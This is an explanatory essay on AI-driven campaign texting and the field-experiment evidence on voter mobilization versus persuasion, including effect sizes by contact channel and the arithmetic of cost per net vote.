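# Will Cheap AI Outreach Shift Campaigns from Persuasion toward Mobilization?

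## Persuasion, mobilization and how their effects are measured

Election campaigns contact voters mainly to persuade or mobilize them. Persuasion means changing which candidate or policy a person supports. Mobilization means getting a person to vote or take some other political action without changing their views. For example, a canvasser might try to persuade an undecided voter by arguing about taxes, or mobilize a loyal supporter by reminding them that the polls close at eight. Campaigns have to decide which of the two to spend each additional dollar on.

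The choice between persuasion and mobilization matters because many elections are close. In the 2018 US House elections, nine districts were decided by less than 1 percent and ten more by less than 2 percent, according to *Why Voter Mobilization Matters*, the opening chapter of Green and Gerber's (2019) handbook for campaigns. The chapter also recounts a long fight over the Kansas State Board of Education, where the majority changed hands several times after 1998 and the teaching of evolution changed with it. Green and Gerber suspect that very few Kansans changed their minds about evolution in those years, and that the majority changed because different people turned out to vote.

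Field evidence has mostly favored mobilization. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) put the best estimate of campaigns' persuasive effect in general elections at zero. They concluded that candidates "may under-invest in voter turnout efforts," as Pacific Standard reported in *Political Campaigns Persuade Few—If Any—Voters*. But that advice dates from a time when only a person could hold a real conversation with a voter. For turnout, Green and Gerber describe a trade-off in which more personal contact works better but is harder to repeat on a large scale. Software that can converse with thousands of people at once might weaken that trade-off for both mobilization and persuasion.

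### What AI outreach is

AI outreach is voter contact in which a language model writes the message, answers replies or conducts the conversation. In the 2026 US midterms it mostly took the form of text messages. Campaigns give the model approved material and instructions for engaging voters, as CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes, and it can then hold thousands of conversations a day. Republican strategist Eric Wilson told NPR in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* that a human still writes and sends the first text in almost all cases. The model takes over when someone answers.

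In Wisconsin, for example, a group called Defend Our Courts backed the liberal candidate Chris Taylor in the April 2026 state supreme court election and texted voters it believed were undecided. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) printed one message, in which the sender asked whether the voter had questions about Taylor's record, introduced itself as "a virtual assistant" and invited a reply "any time before you head to the polls on Tuesday." Suppose a voter writes back to ask what Taylor has done as a judge. The assistant answers within half a minute from material the group supplied. The voter then asks how late the polls stay open, and the assistant answers that too. The first answer is meant to persuade and the second to mobilize, and the same software delivers both at about the same cost.

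More than 1.1 million people received texts in that campaign, and just over 10,000 replied. The reply rate, the share of people contacted who answer and so can have a conversation, was a little under 1 percent.

### The voter file

Campaigns and researchers in the United States both start from the voter file, the official list of registered voters. State officials maintain it so that only eligible citizens vote and nobody votes twice. *Political Campaigns and Big Data* (Nickerson and Rogers, 2014) reports that the file contains each voter's address, date of birth and often phone number, as well as whether they voted in past elections and by what method. Because the ballot is secret, the file doesn't show whom anyone voted for.

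Turnout is unusually easy to study because researchers can check voting records after the election to see whether each person in the experiment voted. Apart from clerical and matching errors, the count is exact, and it includes people who never opened the door or would never have answered a questionnaire. A 2006 turnout experiment in Michigan had more than 300,000 participants, far too many to interview.

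Vote choice has no such record. Imai and Strauss (2011), in *Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects from Randomized Experiments*, point out that a campaign has to survey people to learn whom its contacts persuaded, unless it works with whole areas that have official results. Surveys are small, miss people who do not respond, and depend on what respondents are willing to report. Imai and Strauss reanalyze one case in which a liberal group canvassed for two Democratic candidates for the Pennsylvania State House, and the effect was measured by surveying 2,000 people afterwards. The estimated effect on the vote margin had a standard error of 4 percentage points, so a true effect of 5 points in either direction would have been hard to distinguish from chance. Most estimates of persuasion have a similar limitation.

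### Randomization and the two kinds of effect

For a long time the leading estimates of what contact does to turnout came from surveys that asked people whether a campaign had contacted them and whether they had voted. The most influential put the effect at about 10 percentage points. Gerber and Green (2016), in *Field Experiments on Voter Mobilization*, explain why such a figure deserves suspicion. The gap in turnout between people with and without contact is the sum of two things:

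observed gap = effect of the contact + (turnout the contacted group would have had anyway − turnout of everyone else)

The term in brackets is selection bias. Campaigns know a lot about voters and tend to pursue those who already vote. If a campaign calls people who would have voted at a rate of 70 percent anyway and skips people who vote at a rate of 60 percent, a call with no effect will appear to have raised turnout by 10 points. Faulty memories add to the bias, because respondents who wrongly report a campaign contact are also more likely to wrongly report that they voted. Studies of total campaign spending didn't settle the question either. Their estimates of the cost of moving the margin by one vote ranged from $20 to $500.

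Random assignment removes the bias. The researcher randomly assigns voters on a list to be contacted or to a control group, then compares the two groups' turnout after the election. Habitual voters are equally likely to be assigned to either group, so the bracketed term is zero on average. Each experiment covers only one place and one election, a limit researchers have addressed mainly by running many experiments.

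Experiments report two different effects because campaigns can't reach everyone they try to contact. In a hypothetical example, canvassers try 1,000 doors, with one registered voter behind each. Thirty percent answer, and the conversation raises turnout among them by 8 percentage points. That makes 300 × 0.08 = 24 extra votes, or 2.4 for every hundred doors. The effect is therefore 8 points per person reached (the complier average causal effect) and 2.4 points per person targeted (the intent-to-treat effect). The intent-to-treat effect determines how many votes the campaign gains for its effort.

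To estimate how much canvassing raises turnout among the people it reaches, researchers divide the difference in turnout between the group randomly assigned to canvassing and the control group by the share of the assigned group who answered the door. If turnout is 52.4 percent in the assigned group and 50 percent in the control group, and 30 percent answered, the estimated effect is 2.4 divided by 0.30, or 8 percentage points. This calculation is valid only if the attempt had no effect on people who didn't answer, so leaving them a leaflet would undermine it. Comparing only the people who answered with the control group would be misleading, because people who answer differ from those who don't. In the 1998 New Haven experiment that revived this line of research, they were older and had stronger voting records, according to Bowers, Coppock and Colhoun in *Getting Out the Vote*. The political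 scientist David Nickerson avoided this problem in Denver and Minneapolis in 2002 by having canvassers urge half the people they met to vote and the other half to recycle, so that everyone he compared had answered the door.

With AI outreach, the effect per conversation can be much larger than the effect per person targeted. If each of the roughly 10,000 Wisconsin conversations had raised the voter's chance of turning out by 8 points, again an invented figure, the result would be 800 extra votes. Spread across 1.1 million recipients, that is an effect of about 0.07 points per person targeted, which only an enormous experiment could detect.

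It is also unclear who counts as "reached" by a text message. Someone who reads the opening text but doesn't reply may still be affected by it, since plain reminder texts can raise turnout without any conversation, as they did in a 2006 trial that Imai and Strauss reanalyze. Dividing the whole effect by the reply rate would then credit the chatbot with the first text's effect. A cleaner design would send everyone the same opening text and randomly assign them to a talkative assistant or a dull one.

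### Field experiments and survey experiments

A field experiment takes place in a real campaign, among voters who have not signed up for a study. In a survey experiment, recruited and usually paid participants see a message or hold a conversation and then answer questions. Much of the striking evidence on AI persuasion comes from survey experiments. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analyzed 18,978 conversations from 6,923 people and found that AI was more persuasive than professional canvassers and championship debaters.

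Such a study can measure the effect of a conversation once it happens, but not how many voters would ever have one. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) compares human and AI persuasion under what it calls "forced exposure," and then reports an attempt to recruit people through ads on Meta's platforms. The ad reached 8,253 users and led to 73 conversations in which the user made at least two statements, which is again just under 1 percent. Judging from the transcripts, the paid participants were also more persuadable or more willing to engage than the people who came from Meta. So a survey experiment estimates something close to an effect per person reached, and does so for people who are easier to reach, and perhaps to persuade, than most of the electorate.

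Artificial settings can mislead in other ways. Gerber and Green give the example of a negative advertisement that discourages people from voting in a laboratory, where they can only watch it. At home, the same ad might prompt them to look for more information and leave them more interested. Tadepalli (November 2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for real-world effects matching those found in experiments and reported no evidence of them. This is a reason to distinguish between the two kinds of experiment, though there may still be real-world effects too small to notice.

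### Counting net votes

Comparing persuasion with mobilization requires a common unit. The obvious one is the net vote, a change of one vote in the margin between a candidate and the opponent. Imai and Strauss assign +1 to a person who votes for the campaign's candidate, −1 to one who votes for the opponent, and 0 to one who stays home or votes for a third party.

Leave third parties aside. Let *t* be the chance that a person votes, and *s* the chance that the person is a supporter, meaning someone who would choose the candidate if they voted. The person's expected contribution to the margin is then

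*t* × *s* − *t* × (1 − *s*) = *t* × (2*s* − 1).

Mobilization raises *t* and leaves *s* alone, so a mobilization contact changes the margin by

(rise in turnout) × (2*s* − 1).

Persuasion raises *s* and leaves *t* alone, so a persuasion contact changes it by

2 × (turnout chance) × (change in the chance of choosing the candidate).

The persuasion formula includes a 2 because converting one of the opponent's supporters takes a vote from the opponent and gives one to the candidate, which shifts the margin by two votes. Turning out a supporter who would have stayed home shifts it by only one. The formula also includes the chance that the person votes, because persuading someone who never votes doesn't change the margin.

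In the mobilization formula, the factor (2*s* − 1) is the penalty for bringing the wrong people to the polls. Here are the 1,000 doors again, with the same 24 extra voters each time but different lists of targets:

| Chance that a target is a supporter (*s*) | 2*s* − 1 | Extra voters | Net votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0 | 24 | 24 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 24 | 19.2 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 24 | 12 |
| 50% | 0 | 24 | 0 |
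| 30% | −0.4 | 24 | −9.6 |

On an evenly split list the whole effort cancels itself out, and below that it helps the opponent.

A persuasion drive might target 1,000 people who each have an 80 percent chance of voting, and raise each person's chance of choosing the candidate by 1 point. About 800 of them would vote and 8 of those would switch. Each switch counts twice, for 16 net votes. The drive would need an effect of 1.2 points to match the 19.2 net votes from the 90 percent list, which is half the size of the 2.4-point turnout effect.

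Campaigns have working estimates of both quantities. Nickerson and Rogers describe support scores from 0 to 100, where about 70 of every 100 people who score 70 would prefer the candidate, and turnout scores that give each person's probability of voting. They show how these scores changed targeting in Ohio by clients of Catalist, a data vendor for progressive groups. In 2004 the clients concentrated on likely Democrats, whether or not they needed encouragement. By 2008 the clients concentrated on likely supporters who seldom voted and reliable voters with middling support scores, which roughly matches the two formulas.

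The formulas simplify in ways that sometimes matter. Strictly, *s* should describe the people whom the contact brings to the polls, who may differ from the list as a whole. Nickerson and Rogers write that practitioners usually assume that changing a person's preference does not change the chance of voting, but a single contact can change both. Imai and Strauss report that the Pennsylvania canvass for Democrats ended up mobilizing Republicans. Finally, a campaign's goal is to win rather than to maximize its expected margin, but the margin is much easier to calculate with, and the two goals mostly agree in a close race.

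Cost per net vote is the price of a contact divided by the change in the margin that it produces. At a hypothetical price of $3 a door, the 90 percent list costs $3 / 0.0192, or about $156 per net vote, and the persuasion drive costs $3 / 0.016, or about $188. The price and the effect have to refer to the same people. If 30 percent of people answer, $3 per door is $10 per conversation, and the $10 should be divided by the effect per person reached. Gerber and Green observe that "cost per vote" means the cost of moving the margin by one vote in research on campaign spending, but the cost of one additional voter in research on turnout. On a list where three-quarters are supporters, $50 per additional voter is $100 per net vote.

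### Three questions that evidence can answer

Whether cheap AI outreach will push campaigns toward mobilization depends on the terms of these formulas. The three questions are whether AI increases a contact's effect on turnout or vote choice, whether it lowers the price of a contact, and whether either change alters which strategy is more cost-effective.

The effect of an AI contact must be compared with the effect of what campaigns already do, such as sending a human canvasser or a plain reminder text. Imai and Strauss divide the cost of a contact method into an overhead for setting it up and a cost for each voter. AI can plausibly cut the cost per voter a great deal. But somebody still has to prepare and check the material, and when hardly anyone replies, finding one voter willing to talk can cost more than the conversation itself.

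Cheaper contact alone does not determine which strategy is more cost-effective. If AI cuts the cost of a contact from $3 to 30 cents for both, the two costs above fall to about $16 for mobilization and $19 for persuasion, and mobilization keeps the same proportional advantage. The balance shifts only if AI improves one kind of contact more than the other or reduces its cost by a larger proportion. AI could plausibly reduce the cost of persuasion more, since long conversations have always been expensive and reminders to vote have not, and that would favor persuasion.

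Low prices also let a campaign contact lower-priority people on its list. Persuasion becomes less valuable as these people become less likely to vote, but it still helps as long as it moves some of them toward the candidate. Mobilization stops helping once the next person on the list is as likely to back the opponent as the candidate, even if the contact is free.

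## What voter contact does to turnout

Most kinds of voter contact raise turnout slightly. In a major US election, they usually add less than one voter for every hundred people targeted. Personal contact has the largest effect per person reached, but campaigns fail to reach most of the people they try to contact in person. The ranking of channels therefore depends a good deal on whether effects are measured per person reached or per person targeted.

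### Canvassing

In the New Haven experiment, Alan Gerber and Donald Green studied 29,380 registered voters before the November 1998 general election. They assigned 10,800 to receive no contact and the rest to receive a doorstep visit, one to three mailings, a 30-second phone call or some combination. The visits raised turnout by 8.7 percentage points among the people reached, according to J-PAL's *The Effects of Canvassing, Phone Calls, and Direct Mail on Voter Turnout*. Canvassers appealed to civic duty, the closeness of the election or neighborhood solidarity, and the choice of appeal made no measurable difference. Callers used two of the same appeals, but the calls had no detectable effect. These results suggested that the visit itself raised turnout, rather than what the canvasser said.

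Later averages are much lower than 8.7 points. Bhatti, Dahlgaard and colleagues (2016), in *Is Door-to-Door Canvassing Effective in Europe?*, cite a review of 71 canvassing experiments with an average effect of 2.5 points per person reached (95 percent interval 1.8 to 3.3). Mann and Haenschen, in *A meta-analysis of voter mobilization tactics by electoral salience*, re-analyzed 240 US turnout experiments, 56 of them on canvassing, and found larger effects of 4.6 points per person reached in low-profile elections and 3.1 in major ones. Part of the gap is probably due to weighting. The review's average gives much more weight to the most precise trials, while Mann and Haenschen's method gives more weight to small trials, several of which found very large canvassing effects.

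In the previous section's hypothetical canvass of 1,000 doors, 30 percent of people answered and their turnout rose by 8 points, which added 24 voters. With an increase of 3.1 points, it would add about nine.

Canvassing may also be less effective in Europe. When Bhatti and colleagues pooled the European trials, they found an increase in turnout of 0.78 points per person reached, with an interval from −0.16 to 1.71, so they could not rule out that it has no effect there. Their own trial in Copenhagen reached 36 percent of the households assigned to canvassing and found no increase. Turnout in much of Europe is already high, which leaves fewer people to mobilize, but this may not explain the weaker effect, because they found no strong relationship between turnout and effect size on either continent. European voters may be less used to political visitors, and European canvassers less practiced.

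### Mail and phone calls

In New Haven, each mailing raised turnout by 0.5 points per person targeted. Mann and Haenschen's averages for ordinary mail are lower, at 0.46 points in low-profile elections and 0.28 in major ones. In presidential years the average is 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Letters that apply social pressure have much larger effects, as discussed below.

The effect of phone calls seems to depend on what the caller does. After their 1998 calls failed, Gerber and Green ran a much larger trial in Iowa and Michigan in 2002, in which two commercial phone banks called 60,000 people. The calls produced roughly one additional voter for every 280 people the callers spoke to. That year David Nickerson paid a phone bank extra to have its callers speak slowly, pause for questions and remember earlier conversations. His calls in the last week before the election produced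 one additional voter for every 20 people reached, but earlier calls had no apparent effect.

A 2004 experiment in North Carolina and Missouri compared phone scripts. A standard script raised turnout by 1.2 points per person reached. A chattier one, in which callers asked whether people knew their polling place and told them if they didn't, raised it by 3.4 points. But the longest script, in which callers also asked people to recruit friends and neighbors, raised it by about 1.4 points, or one voter for every 69 completed calls. So a better conversation can help, but nobody has reliably identified what makes it better.

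Volunteer callers raise turnout more than paid callers on average. Mann and Haenschen estimate that in major elections, volunteers raise turnout by 2.3 percentage points among the people they reach, and professionals by 0.7. A second call can also help if the person answered the first. In *When does increasing mobilization effort increase turnout?*, reminder calls added 1.2 points among people who had been reached before. The experimenters suspected that people were voting to return a favor, so they tested this by offering in some first calls to call back with a reminder. The offer did not raise turnout beyond the effect of the second call.

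The larger problem is that far fewer people now answer the phone. Mann and Haenschen report that contact rates at professional phone centers fell from 36 percent in 1997 to 6 percent in 2018, and that volunteer phone bank organizers expect to reach 10 to 12 percent. At a 10 percent contact rate, an effect of 2.3 percentage points per person reached is only 0.23 points per person targeted.

Automated calls have no live caller, and for years most experiments found that they had little or no effect on turnout. Kling and Stratmann (2022), in *Large-Scale Evidence for the Effectiveness of Partisan GOTV Robo Calls*, found a small effect in the 2014 midterms of three additional votes per thousand people targeted (0.3 percentage points). An earlier version, *The Efficacy of Political Advertising* (Kling and Stratmann, 2016), describes a design meant to detect any effect. The calls went to likely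 Republicans in six states who had voted in exactly two of the previous four primary and general elections, which excluded both habitual voters and people very unlikely to vote.

Households in the trial received one, three or six calls over several days. Three calls worked best, adding seven votes per thousand people called. With six calls, the effect was no longer statistically significant. The extra calls may have annoyed people, or the estimate may just be noisy, but the trial doesn't support the idea that a nearly free message is worth repeating indefinitely.

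### Text messages

Texting matters most here because most AI outreach uses it. Early research on texting was partly a test of why voter contact works. The usual explanation is that canvassing makes voters feel socially connected. Allison Dale and Aaron Strauss argued instead that registered voters have already shown an interest in voting, and that for some of them "a noticeable reminder is sufficient to drive them to the polls" (abstract quoted by the blog iRevolutions, 2009). Text messages are impersonal but hard to miss, so they are a good way to test the two explanations against each other.

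Their 2006 trial found an increase of 3.1 points per person targeted, with an interval from 0.9 to 5.3, according to the trial-by-trial data in Mann and Haenschen's *Supplemental Materials*. But these were "warm" texts, from organizations that already had some relationship with the recipient. Two later trials in California used "cold" texts, from a sender with no such relationship, and found increases of 0.7 points per person targeted before a 2009 municipal election and 0.9 before a 2010 primary. These results still supported the theory, but the effect was much smaller. *Moving the campaign from the front door to the front pocket*, by Bhatti, Dahlgaard and colleagues, reports four trials in Denmark with more than 300,000 voters and a pooled effect of 0.74 points per person targeted.

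Two very large experiments have since produced lower numbers. Before the European Parliament election of May 2019, researchers in Sweden randomly chose 250,000 people to receive one text, from a sample of about 3.16 million residents who each had a single cellphone number. The text gave the day of the election, told recipients that democracy depends on engaged citizens like them and asked them not to forget to vote. Because Swedish records cover nearly everyone in the country, the researchers could check whether these people voted and whether their relatives and colleagues did too.

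The text raised turnout among the people targeted by 0.3 percentage points, with an interval from 0.13 to 0.48. Even the top of that interval is not much more than half the average effect in earlier text trials, which was about 0.8 points. The researchers had registered their analysis in advance and expected a result at the low end. Earlier trials were mostly far smaller, and small trials are less likely to be published if their results are unimpressive. Many had also texted groups likely to respond, such as young people.

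A reminder sent to one person might also bring a spouse or a grown child to the polls. For each household member who received the text, another member's chance of voting rose by an estimated 0.15 percentage points, about half the effect on the recipient. But the interval runs from −0.03 to 0.34, so the spillover may not exist. The texts showed no effect on recipients' colleagues, and that estimate was precise enough to rule out an increase of 0.1 percentage points.

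Among household members who seldom vote, turnout fell by 0.45 percentage points for each relative who got a text. The drop came entirely from texts sent at noon, not those sent at 7 p.m. The researchers speculate that the noon reminder led some committed voters to vote early and alone, and that relatives who would have gone with them on Election Day then stayed home. They had no early voting data to test this.

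Katherine Haenschen and colleagues tested text messages with Vote.org, a nonprofit that registers and mobilizes voters, during the 2018 US midterms. Their trial, published in 2026, had about 7.1 million participants in more than two dozen states. That is more than all other published text-message experiments combined, according to Northeastern Global News' *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds*. The texts raised turnout among the people targeted by 0.25 percentage points. At that rate, a campaign that texted 100,000 of its supporters in a close House district could expect about 250 extra voters.

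The experiment also varied when the texts went out and what they asked. In 13 states with widespread early in-person voting, the researchers randomly assigned people to get texts encouraging early voting, Election Day voting or both. The early-voting texts got people to vote sooner but did not increase turnout. This fits at least the first step of the Swedish conjecture, that a reminder can change when people vote without changing how many vote.

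VoteAmerica's *We sent 25 million "cold" text messages and ran 16 different RCTs* summarizes the evaluations of Vote.org's 2018 texting program and gives more detail on wording. The standard series gave the election date, invited recipients to join millions of others in voting and then supplied a polling place address. One test compared it with a version that applied some social pressure by thanking people for being registered and reminding them that whether they vote is public record. A third version told recipients that they had the power to influence the election. The estimated effects on turnout per person targeted were 0.50 percentage points for social pressure, 0.26 for the appeal to influence and 0.11 for the standard texts. The effect of the standard texts was not statistically significant.

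In a separate test, asking recipients to get friends and family to vote raised turnout by 0.22 points, compared with 0.10 for the standard series. Prompting people to add the election to their phone's calendar had no detectable effect. In Texas and Florida, adding the names of the candidates for governor also made no difference.

Haenschen concludes that a text should allude to the social side of voting and mention Election Day. The evidence for the social part is only suggestive. The standard texts raised turnout by 0.10 to 0.50 percentage points in different tests, so the setting matters at least as much as the wording. When Vote.org repeated the social pressure test in a Mississippi runoff three weeks after the midterms, the two versions did equally well. Bhatti and colleagues generally found no significant differences between messages in Denmark.

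The effect depended more clearly on who received the texts. The ordinary program had no effect on people with a 70 to 80 percent predicted chance of voting. When the evaluators dropped doubtful phone number matches and people who had received only early-voting texts, the average effect rose from 0.26 to 0.42 percentage points per person targeted. A more accurate phone list may therefore increase turnout as much as a better message would.

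In *Mobilizing Peripheral Partisan Voters*, Shaw, Dun and Heise (2022) compared texts, canvassing, mail and phone calls among evangelical Christians with middling turnout records in three contested California congressional districts in 2018. Texts raised turnout significantly, as did any other form of contact followed by a text in late October. Canvassing alone had minimal effects. They challenge the view that impersonal contact must be less effective than personal contact, but they give reasons to be skeptical of the canvassing result, which concerns one religious group in one state.

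Across all trials in major elections, Mann and Haenschen's averages still show that canvassing raises turnout more per person targeted than cold texts do. Canvassers need to reach only about 7 percent of their targets to match the texts' effect, and they usually reach far more, but the texts cost much less.

### Digital advertising

Online advertising can reach more people than canvassers or phone banks, and the largest trial of it found no average effect on turnout. Minali Aggarwal and colleagues (2023), in *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*, evaluated an $8.9 million program of social media ads against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden in the 2020 presidential election. The ads ran for eight months in five battleground states and targeted voters who did not follow politics closely and whom the campaign's models classed as persuadable.

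The average effect was zero, but the effect differed between the two sides. Per person targeted, turnout rose by 0.4 points among people who leaned toward Biden and fell by 0.3 points among those who leaned toward Trump. The fall is no larger than its standard error, so on its own it is weak evidence that the ads discouraged anyone from voting. The evidence for the 0.7-point gap between the groups is stronger, though the gap is only just statistically significant by the usual test.

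This complicates the net vote formula from the previous section, in which mobilizing an evenly split list gains nothing, because the formula assumes that a contact affects both sides' turnout equally. If a message raises turnout on one side but not the other, even a split list can yield net votes. With the 2020 estimates, 1,000 people split evenly would yield about 3.5 net votes if every leaner who voted did so as predicted. The program aimed to persuade, but voter files record only turnout, so the trial could not show directly whether the ads changed anyone's choice of candidate.

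### Smaller effects in major elections

Researchers often run turnout trials in low-profile local elections and primaries, because the effects there are large enough to detect with a modest sample. Campaigns then apply the results to presidential and midterm elections. Mann and Haenschen re-analyzed the 240 experiments to compare effects in the two settings. They classed even-year general elections with US House seats on the ballot as high-salience, meaning they attract a lot of public attention, and all others as low-salience. Effects were 33 to 76 percent smaller in high-salience elections, depending on the channel.

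Two things may explain why voter contact raises turnout less in big elections. First, almost everyone who is easy to mobilize votes anyway, and the people left over tend to be less interested in politics or to feel less of a duty to vote. Second, the control group also hears from other campaigns. The same experiment may compare one contact with none in a quiet primary, but thirteen contacts with twelve in a presidential race.

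The table shows their figures as effects per person targeted, with assumed contact rates of 20 percent for canvassers and 10 percent for live callers. Mann and Haenschen use the same rates in their projections.

| Channel | Low-salience elections (points) | High-salience elections (points) | Experiments (low / high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social pressure mail | 2.45 | 1.38 | 15 / 5 |
| Canvassing | 0.92 | 0.61 | 32 / 24 |
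| Other mail | 0.46 | 0.28 | 47 / 38 |
| Volunteer calls | 0.36 | 0.23 | 12 / 20 |
| Cold texts | 0.58 | 0.22 | 6 / 4 |
| Paid calls | 0.17 | 0.07 | 8 / 14 |
| Automated calls | 0.58 | 0.00 | 5 / 2 |

On this basis, canvassing loses much of its advantage. In a high-salience election, canvassers would have to reach more than 45 percent of their targets to match social pressure mail, but they typically reach 25 to 30 percent.

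Some of these numbers are uncertain. The largest drop in the range, 76 percent, is for warm texts, but the data contain only one low-salience trial of them, with an interval from −10 to 16 points. The next largest drop in the range is 62 percent, for cold texts. The drop for canvassing could be chance, because the intervals for the two kinds of election overlap widely, though every channel in the table moves in the same direction. The figures for automated calls are the least reliable. Mann and Haenschen count Kling and Stratmann's trial as low-salience even though it took place at the November 2014 general election. The zero for high-salience elections comes from only two trials, which Mann and Haenschen consider too few to draw conclusions from, so the range excludes automated calls.

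The cold-text figure for major elections is based on four trials, all from 2016. The 2018 Vote.org trial, which is not among the 240, independently supports it, with almost the same effect of 0.25 points. An unknown number of other experiments never became public. Academics have trouble publishing null results, and political organizations may hide both their failures and their most effective tactics, so Mann and Haenschen can't tell whether the missing trials would raise or lower the averages.

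The second reason bears directly on AI. If software lets every campaign send several times as many messages, voters in contested races will receive more of them, and each message should have less effect. Average effects from 2016 or 2018 may then be too high for elections in which every campaign has the same tools.

### What gets people to vote, and what a machine could supply

Three explanations for these effects have a well-known experiment behind them, and they make different demands on whoever, or whatever, sends the message.

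A reminder to vote is the simplest kind of contact to send. It requires only a phone number and a date, which ordinary software has handled for years. A language model might phrase the reminder better, but large gains in turnout are unlikely given the results of the wording tests.

Social pressure works by making people feel that others will know whether they voted. Before Michigan's August 2006 primary, Alan Gerber, Donald Green and Christopher Larimer mailed one of four letters to about 80,000 households (*Social Pressure and Voter Turnout*, 2008). A letter that only mentioned civic duty raised turnout by 1.8 percentage points per person targeted. The harshest letter listed whether the recipients and their neighbors had voted in recent elections and promised an updated list after the primary. That letter raised turnout by 8.1 points, close to the effect of a doorstep conversation per person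 reached in New Haven. Later social pressure letters have mostly been milder, with smaller effects, and Mann and Haenschen note concerns about a backlash against the sender.

Automated systems can already apply this kind of pressure. Kling and Stratmann describe an automated call before a 2008 primary that told people they had voted in the last two general elections but not in the last primary, and that such records are public. Turnout rose by about 2 percentage points among those reached. The effect was weaker when the experimenters tried again that November. The pressure comes from the public record, so a language model adds little to it. A model could discuss each person's voting history with them, but people might well resent this more than reading it in a letter.

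Of the ways contact can raise turnout, helping people make a plan to vote is best suited to conversation. David Nickerson and Todd Rogers (2010), in *Do You Have a Voting Plan?*, tested phone scripts in an experiment with 287,228 people before Pennsylvania's 2008 Democratic presidential primary. In one script, callers asked people what time they would vote, where they would be coming from and what they would be doing beforehand. This script raised turnout by 4.1 points per person reached, while a standard script encouraging people to vote had no significant effect. The gain was 9.1 points among people who were the only eligible voter in their household, but there was no gain in households with more eligible voters, perhaps because people who live together already make such plans.

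Campaigns have tried to do this by text message. ideas42's *Young Voters in the 2018 Midterm Elections* (2019) describes texts that prompted young people to plan when they would vote, where they would be coming from and how they would get to the polls. A campaign sending one-way texts can't respond to the answers, but with a language model it can. If a voter replies that she will go after work, the campaign can tell her that the polls close at eight and ask whether she has a ride. It can also text her again on the morning of the election, which is roughly what the more successful phone banks did.

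The little evidence so far on scripted text exchanges is discouraging. VoteAmerica describes a trial before Alabama's 2017 special election in which some texts asked people how important voting was and invited those who answered to text back their reasons, while others only gave information. The trial's overall estimate for the effect of texting on turnout was −0.10 percentage points per person targeted, with an interval from −0.69 to 0.49. That estimate doesn't isolate the effect of exchanging reasons, and a fixed script is a weak stand-in for a model that responds to what people write. Chatbot trials, discussed in a later section, are better evidence on that point.

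A relationship with the voter is harder for AI to supply. In a trial during the 2018 midterms, texts from friends raised turnout by 8.3 percentage points among the people reached, with a wide interval from 1.2 to 15.3. A campaign's AI assistant has no such friendship with voters, but it could help a volunteer decide which friends to write to.

Low reply rates limit the result even where a machine can supply the mechanism. Suppose that 1 percent of the people who get a text start a conversation, about the rate in the Wisconsin campaign, and that the conversation raises their turnout by 4.1 points, as Nickerson and Rogers's planning calls did. The conversations would then add about 0.04 points per person targeted. The opening text alone would add 0.25 points if it works as well as the texts in the Vote.org trial. To match that at the same reply rate, the conversations would have to raise turnout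 by 25 points among the people who reply, about three times the effect of a doorstep visit in New Haven.

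## What voter contact does to vote choice

In US general elections, the average effect of campaign contact on candidate choice is so small that researchers can't distinguish it from zero. Contact does seem to persuade people in some settings, mainly when the ballot shows no party labels or the election is still months away.

### The 49 field experiments

Kalla and Broockman based their estimate of zero on 40 earlier studies of mail, phone calls, canvassing and advertising, and nine of their own. Most of the earlier studies measured vote choice by surveying people after the contact, and a few used official precinct results. If a survey hadn't asked about vote choice, Kalla and Broockman used the closest question, such as whether the person had a favorable view of the candidate. Where possible, they used the effect per person reached.

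Many of the earlier studies were too small to be informative on their own. One canvass in two Pennsylvania State House districts produced an estimated effect of −30 points, with an interval from −60 to just above zero. Even combined, the eight earlier studies of personal contact close to an election had a standard error of 1.7 points.

For their own studies, Kalla and Broockman worked with Working America, a canvassing organization affiliated with the AFL-CIO labor federation. Seven of the nine studies were randomized and followed the same steps. Working America first invited voters by mail to take an online survey, which asked dozens of questions on politics and society so that voters wouldn't connect it with a later visit. Canvassers then called on the people who had responded. The persuasive script had them ask which issue mattered most to the voter and explain the candidates' records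 on it. A randomly chosen comparison group heard an unrelated script with the same opening. Working America then surveyed everyone in both groups who had come to the door. As in Nickerson's recycling experiment, this limits the comparison to people willing to answer. The nine studies increased the statistical evidence on personal contact about tenfold.

| Type of election and contact | Average effect (points) | 95 percent interval |
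|---|---|---|
| General election, personal contact in the last two months | 0.58 | −0.50 to 1.66 |
| General election, mail and advertising in the last two months | 0.28 | −0.27 to 0.83 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured immediately | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Primaries | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measures | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

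Across the earlier studies of contact in the last two months of a general election, the average effect was 0.13 points, or about one voter in 800. The top of the interval is about one in 175. Experiments that used precinct results averaged −0.02 points, so inaccurate survey answers probably don't explain the lack of an effect.

If canvassers reach 100 people who each have an 80 percent chance of voting, the net vote formulas imply that an effect of 0.58 points on vote choice would yield about 0.9 net votes. Canvassing to raise turnout in a major election adds about 3.1 voters per 100 people reached, which is 2.5 net votes if 90 percent of them are supporters. Persuasion could match that, but only if its effect is near the top of its interval, so mobilization looks like the better use of a canvasser's time.

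The comparison is much less clear for mail. Ordinary turnout mail yields about 0.2 net votes per 100 people in a major election, on the same 90 percent list. The equivalent estimate for persuasive mail and advertising is about 0.45, with an interval from −0.4 to 1.3. Kalla and Broockman also learned of at least five unpublished experiments that found no effect, so the true average may be lower. But the effect of turnout mail is so small that persuasive mail could produce more votes even if its effect were too small to detect. The same is probably true of text messages.

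### Early contact and unusual candidates

Kalla and Broockman found two rare circumstances in which contact seemed to change votes in general elections. One is contact long before election day, when the effect is measured immediately. Most of the table's uncertainty about early contact comes from one study that tested seven kinds of outreach. Without that study, the average effect is 3.2 points, with an interval from 1.3 to 5.0.

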